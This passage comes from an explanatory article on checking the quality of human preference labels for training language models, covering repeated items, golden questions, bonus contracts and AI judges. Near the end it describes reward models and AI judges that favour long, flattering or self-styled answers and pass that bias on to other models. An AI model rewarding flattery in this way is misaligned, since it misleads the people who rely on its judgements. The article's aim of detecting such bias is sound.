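where η is again the share of pairs the annotator judges carefully. Here δ measures how unstable careful judgements are, with 0 meaning that they never change. If δ is 0.2, a fully careful annotator matches on 90% of repeats, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs matches on 82%. Telling these two apart takes about 120 repeated pairs, assuming a 5% chance of passing the less careful annotator and an 80% chance of passing the careful one. In the 70-to-30 example, the same test would need almost 6,000 comparisons with the expert. Real datasets contain some easier pairs. The researchers estimate that expert checks need 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on three of four datasets, and that is a lower limit for the best conceivable test.

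Repeated items can miss an annotator who is consistently bad, such as someone who always picks the longer answer. Swapping the order of the two answers on the repeat at least exposes anyone who always clicks the one on the left. The calculation also assumes that careful people seldom change their minds, but the PRISM ratings suggest that they do on some questions. A team should therefore repeat pairs in which one answer is clearly better, or it will penalise people for being undecided.

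Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That many repeats are enough to catch someone who answers at random, but far too few to detect an annotator who is careless on one pair in five.

### Golden questions

Some preference pairs do have an answer that nearly everyone accepts. Liu, Cai and colleagues call these golden questions, the preference equivalent of gold items. Their answers must be nearly certain, because a wrong answer on a closely matched pair doesn't show how much effort the annotator made. The questions must also look like the rest of the work.

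To find candidates, the researchers took the pairs for which an existing reward model's predicted preference was furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. Experts can then review the selection, which is important because a reward model that has learned to favour long or flattering answers will confidently prefer such answers, and annotators who resist the bias would fail the test.

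In a study of 90 annotators on Prolific, the researchers compared golden questions with a standard survey check in which people are told which option to select. With both, people who answered every check correctly were more accurate on the ordinary pairs than people who missed at least one, but the gap was larger with golden questions. Instructed checks are easy to spot, so an annotator can pass them and still rush through everything else. Golden questions are meant to reveal this rushing. Like other easy test questions, they can't show whether an annotator understands a difficult answer.

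### How a bonus can make care worthwhile

Both papers treat payment as a problem of hidden effort, in which the annotator decides how much care to take and the company sees only the results of its checks. Under the simplest contract, the company pays a base wage plus a bonus if the annotator's work passes the checks.

Suppose an annotator gets 95% of golden questions right when careful and tosses a coin otherwise. The company hides 50 golden questions in the work and pays $100 for at least 45 correct answers. The annotator would need $40 to make up for the extra effort of being careful on every pair instead of half of them.

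| Pairs judged carefully | Chance of the bonus | Expected bonus | Cost of extra effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 80% | 28% | $28 | $24 | $4 |
| 90% | 66% | $66 | $32 | $34 |
| 100% | 96% | $96 | $40 | $56 |

Full care pays best here. With a $30 bonus, full care would bring in only $29 on average, so the annotator would do better to stay at half care.

With a single threshold, annotators who know it can ease off until they are just safely above it, and the more questions the company checks, the closer to the threshold they can go. A linear contract instead pays for every golden question answered correctly, so extra care always raises expected pay. At $4 per correct answer, moving from half care to full care adds about $45 to expected pay, and the company can lower the base wage to compensate.

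Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that linear contracts also reduce the company's loss faster than a single bonus does as checks are added. They measure this loss against an ideal case in which the company could observe effort directly. With n checks, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n for linear contracts and 1/√(n log n) for a single bonus. Quadrupling the checks therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter with linear contracts, but only to a little under half with a single bonus.

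These results assume that annotators understand the contract and respond to it rationally. The Prolific experiment compared types of question, not payment schemes, so it doesn't show that a bonus made anyone more careful. In Beck and colleagues' study of AI suggestions, a bonus for the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect, though a prize that most people can't win is a weaker incentive than one that any careful person can earn. The choice of check also matters, because a bonus for self-consistency alone would reward annotators for always following a simple rule such as "pick the longer answer".

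### AI judges

AI models now supply many preference labels. GPT-4o, for example, rated newly generated pairs of answers for Tulu 3, a family of language models with a published training history. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect AI judges to take over a growing share of this work, but do not say how large that share is now. Ghafouri and colleagues note, however, that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, even as companies make more use of rewards that a program can verify.

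Fatigue and pay don't affect an AI judge, and it may give more consistent answers than a crowd. Consistency reduces the random errors that shrink score differences, but the scores then reflect any bias the judge has in full. A judge trained on human preferences can inherit the annotators' preference for agreement or polish. It may also favour its own style and pass that style on to a model whose developers never employed the original annotators. Adding judges trained on the same labels won't average out a bias they share.

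A team can test an AI judge in much the same way as it would test a human annotator. It can swap the order of the answers, reword a prompt without changing its meaning, and include pairs in which the more flattering or polished answer is wrong. For those pairs, the team still needs someone who knows the right answer.
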